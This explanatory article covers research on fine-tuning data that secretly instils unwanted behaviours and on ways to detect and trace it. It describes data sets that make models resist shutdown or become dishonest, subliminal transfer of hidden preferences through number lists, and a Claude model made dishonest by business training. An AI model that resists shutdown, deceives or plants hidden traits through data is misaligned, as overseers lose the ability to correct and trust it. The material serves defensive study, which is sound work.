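| Logit-linear selection | A program measures how much such instructions raise the probability of each answer in an existing data set, and keeps the highest-scoring examples |

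Ye and colleagues also scored how natural each data set looked and how hard its effect was to predict. For naturalness, a language model compared two data sets at a time and chose the one more like real training data. For predictability, three language models read the examples and each picked the likely effect from the list of eight behaviours. All three picked wrongly for 20 per cent of the data sets.

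A long enough search can find data sets that merely exploit its judge's weaknesses, so stronger judges that the search had never used gave the final scores. Under these judges, 6,575 of 9,119 candidates still raised the behaviour above the model's normal rate. But the judges graded answers already collected, without a second training run, so some data sets probably passed by luck. Ye and colleagues report that some data sets don't reproduce their effect when used for training again, and that many of the effects are modest.

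Still, the effects extend beyond one small model. When the team fine-tuned five other models from the Qwen and Llama families, 72 per cent of the data sets raised the behaviour in all five. Among the data sets that had fooled all three language models, the figure was 53 per cent.

### Can researchers predict the effect?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read nine data sets each and choose each one's effect from the same list. One of the nine was an attention check, which four people failed. The other 21 made 168 predictions, with a median time of 2.6 minutes.

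Many data sets caused several of the behaviours, so the team counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour that the data set caused. Under this scoring, a random guess was right half the time. The table also gives the results under the original scoring, which accepted only the behaviour the search had targeted.

| Who predicted | Any behaviour caused | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
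| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did a little better than chance and the language model did much better. However, the figure of 86 per cent overstates the language model's skill at reading the data. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 67 per cent of the data sets caused. Ye and colleagues think so many did because fine-tuning on their data makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown, where it would otherwise give a disclaimer. Someone who always chose resisting shutdown would have beaten the researchers without reading any data, so the stricter column is a better measure of skill.

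Real developers have a harder task because they have no list of eight possible effects to choose from. When a language model made four guesses about each data set without such a list, none matched the intended behaviour at all for 19 per cent of the data sets.

### Measuring how the model reacts to the data

Before training, a developer can also study the internal activity that the data produces in the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. To find one, they prompt a model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then subtract the average activity in the second set from the average in the first.

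To screen data, the developer runs the training answers through the model and measures how far the model's activity lies along the vector. This measurement is called the projection. Suppose, for simplicity, that activity consists of two numbers instead of thousands, the dishonesty vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activity on the training answers is (5, 10). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If honest answers to the same prompts have an average activity of (4, 7), their projection is 8. The excess of 3 is a warning that the data may make the model less honest. The developer can repeat the calculation on single examples to decide which ones to review first.

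*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then showed that trait. For their own test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already favoured, and built two false data sets about each. For one, they told the model writing the answers to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which that outcome was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, leaving only questions and answers.

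The plain assertions caused more misalignment than the coherent story for 11 of the 12 events. Persona vectors flagged both kinds of data as more dishonest and more prone to hallucination than matching true data, but scored the two similarly, so they did not show which would cause more misalignment. Among filters that read the text, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false data set and GPT-4o at most 1.2 per cent, although both caught at least 76 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

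The answers a model favours before training may be a better guide to how it will behave afterwards. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on answers with five degrees of wrongness, in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly a model favoured the correct answers before training, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject on one of the two tests they used. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 to over 60 per cent. But each correlation is based on only a handful of data sets. The researchers suspect that training on true new information carries the same risk if it conflicts with the answers the model already favours, though they tested only false information.

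Another limit of persona vectors is that they cover only the traits somebody thought to check. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data instead. It uses preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and looks for internal features that distinguish the two. Applied to Dolci, an open data set, the method showed that training on the preferences made a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules. SFT data has no rejected answers, so a developer would need something else to compare the targets with, such as the model's own answers to the same prompts.

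### When every example looks harmless

Reading the examples can fail completely if the text carries no visible sign of the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
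3. A program deletes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

One student answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A plausible explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. The bias can't be seen in any single list, but thousands of lists share it, so training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce it. The same weights affect what the student writes about animals. In support, Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when the digits that the teacher and student would choose differently were left out.

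In the original experiments, the effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on the rank of the LoRA update and on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often a Qwen model named the wolf after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

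| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | "You are ChatGPT" | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 61.0% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also never appeared for dolphins, or in the Llama 3.1 model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Their evidence is good for the open models they tested. However, the original study found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Developers who use LoRA should test a trained model with the system prompt from its training data, because a different prompt can hide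 the effect.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects in advance. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in their data. Their own method averages the model's internal activity over the training examples, multiplies the average by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the untrained model's activity while it answers test questions. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each favourite.

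| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four, but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and got New York City badly wrong. The researchers also tried several strengths and reported the best result, which a developer making a real forecast couldn't do.

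The method needs about a fifth of the computing time that training does, but this saves little time because fine-tuning on the panda data took only 42 minutes on one graphics processor. A trial run is a more reliable test if a developer already knows which behaviour to look for, so prediction would be most valuable for behaviours that nobody has thought to test.

### Estimating the influence of one example

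When a trained model gives a bad answer, the developer can use data attribution to try to find the training examples that caused it. The most direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing 10,000 examples this way, at 42 minutes each, would take about 290 days on one processor.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The formula for deleting one example is

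change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

The loss is the model's loss on the answer that the developer wants to explain, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient g(answer) lists how steeply that loss changes with each of the model's weights, and g(example) lists the same for the training example. H, the curvature, measures how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts g(example) into how far the example would move the weights. A positive result means that deleting the example would make the answer less likely, so the example supported it.

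The estimate can be checked on a small case, the question about Australia's capital. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, equal to Canberra's score minus Sydney's. It has learned from 80 Canberra and 20 Sydney targets, so it gives Sydney a probability of 0.2. The loss on the answer Sydney is 1.61, and its slope with respect to the weight is 0.8. A Sydney training example has the same slope, and a Canberra example has a slope of −0.2. The curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

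| Deleted example | Estimated change in the loss on Sydney | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One Sydney | (1/100) × 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.16 = 0.040 | 0.041 |
| One Canberra | (1/100) × 0.8 × (−0.2) / 0.16 = −0.010 | −0.010 |

The estimate is accurate for one deletion but not for many. Deleting all 20 Sydney examples gives an estimated change of 0.8, which would leave Sydney with a probability of about 9 per cent. But a model retrained without those examples would never answer Sydney.

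For a real model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached the best fit, but SFT often stops before that point.

A cheaper approach leaves out the curvature and checks whether the answer and the example push the weights in similar directions:

similarity = g(answer) · g(example) / (length of g(answer) × length of g(example))

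The result ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the answer's gradient is (3, 4). A training example with gradient (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with gradient (30, 0) has 90 / (5 × 30) = 0.6. Without dividing by the lengths, the scores would be 24 and 90, and the less similar example would rank higher. An example with very surprising text can have a large gradient, so without that division it can appear near the top of many unrelated searches.

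### Attribution against simpler methods

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods with two simpler methods on the models they had trained on planted false facts. One looks for shared words, and the other compares the internal activity that two texts produce. The researchers had changed names in the supporting examples, which made word matching less useful than in earlier tests. The table shows the share of relevant training examples that each method ranked in its top 50.

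| Method | Pythia (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similar internal activity | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradients, not divided by length | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Gradient similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |

Jiao and colleagues overstate their results when they write that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods. On the largest model, gradient similarity only tied with internal activity, and gradients without the division did worse than word matching. The two approximate influence functions in the comparison were too computationally demanding to run on that model.

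In another test, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each ranking from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing the unsafe examples nearer the top. They then added safe refusals of harmful requests to the data and repeated the test. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a safety classifier for comparison.

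| Method | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Similar internal activity | 98.9 | 58.5 |
| Gradient similarity | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 82.7 | 81.7 |

The tracing methods often confused refusals to explain how to make a weapon with answers that explained it, because the two have a lot in common. A developer who deleted the methods' top results could therefore remove the examples that teach the model to refuse. A classifier is safer for openly harmful text, but it would not flag the wolf-loving teacher's numbers. A tracing method could still be tried on them, since it needs only a sample of the unwanted behaviour to start its search.

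Attribution was less useful for choosing good training data. Gradient similarity used about 11 times as much computation as picking examples at random, and the resulting models did slightly worse on all three tests.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Attribution scores are estimates, so they can only point to suspect examples. To test whether those examples caused the behaviour, a developer can delete them, retrain from the same starting model and measure the behaviour again. This is stronger evidence because it measures the effect of removing the examples instead of estimating it. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that one gradient-based method ranked as most unsafe, and the retrained model was safer.

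The comparison also needs several training runs of each version. It needs a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, too, because a smaller data set can itself change behaviour.

Deleting suspect examples as a group is usually better than deleting them one at a time. Removing one of the 20 Sydney examples lowers the probability of that answer only from 20 to 19.2 per cent, which most tests would miss, but removing all 20 eliminates it. If the behaviour persists, the developer may have missed similar examples, or the model may have learned the behaviour in pretraining. With subliminal learning, the bias is spread over thousands of number lists, so there may be no small group to delete, and the developer would then have to replace the whole source.

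### Business skills and dishonesty in Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that some of the training for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. This training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit the model. Anthropic discovered the problem after releasing Opus 4.7 and removed the training for Opus 4.8.

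Both models were tested on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour that earlier models had shown in the simulation, but Opus 4.8 made much less money.

| Effort setting | Final balance, Opus 4.7 | Final balance, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
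| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating. The removed training was meant to teach the model to resist scams and negotiate well, so the explanation is plausible. But the two models differ in other ways, and the balances don't come from a controlled retraining test. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since it was 27 per cent at high effort and 73 per cent at maximum.

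The system card does not say whether the removed training was supervised. It refers to "training environments", a term more common in reinforcement learning, so the case may not involve example answers. The case still shows that removing the source of a fault can also remove something useful. Anthropic says it is working on new training to improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.
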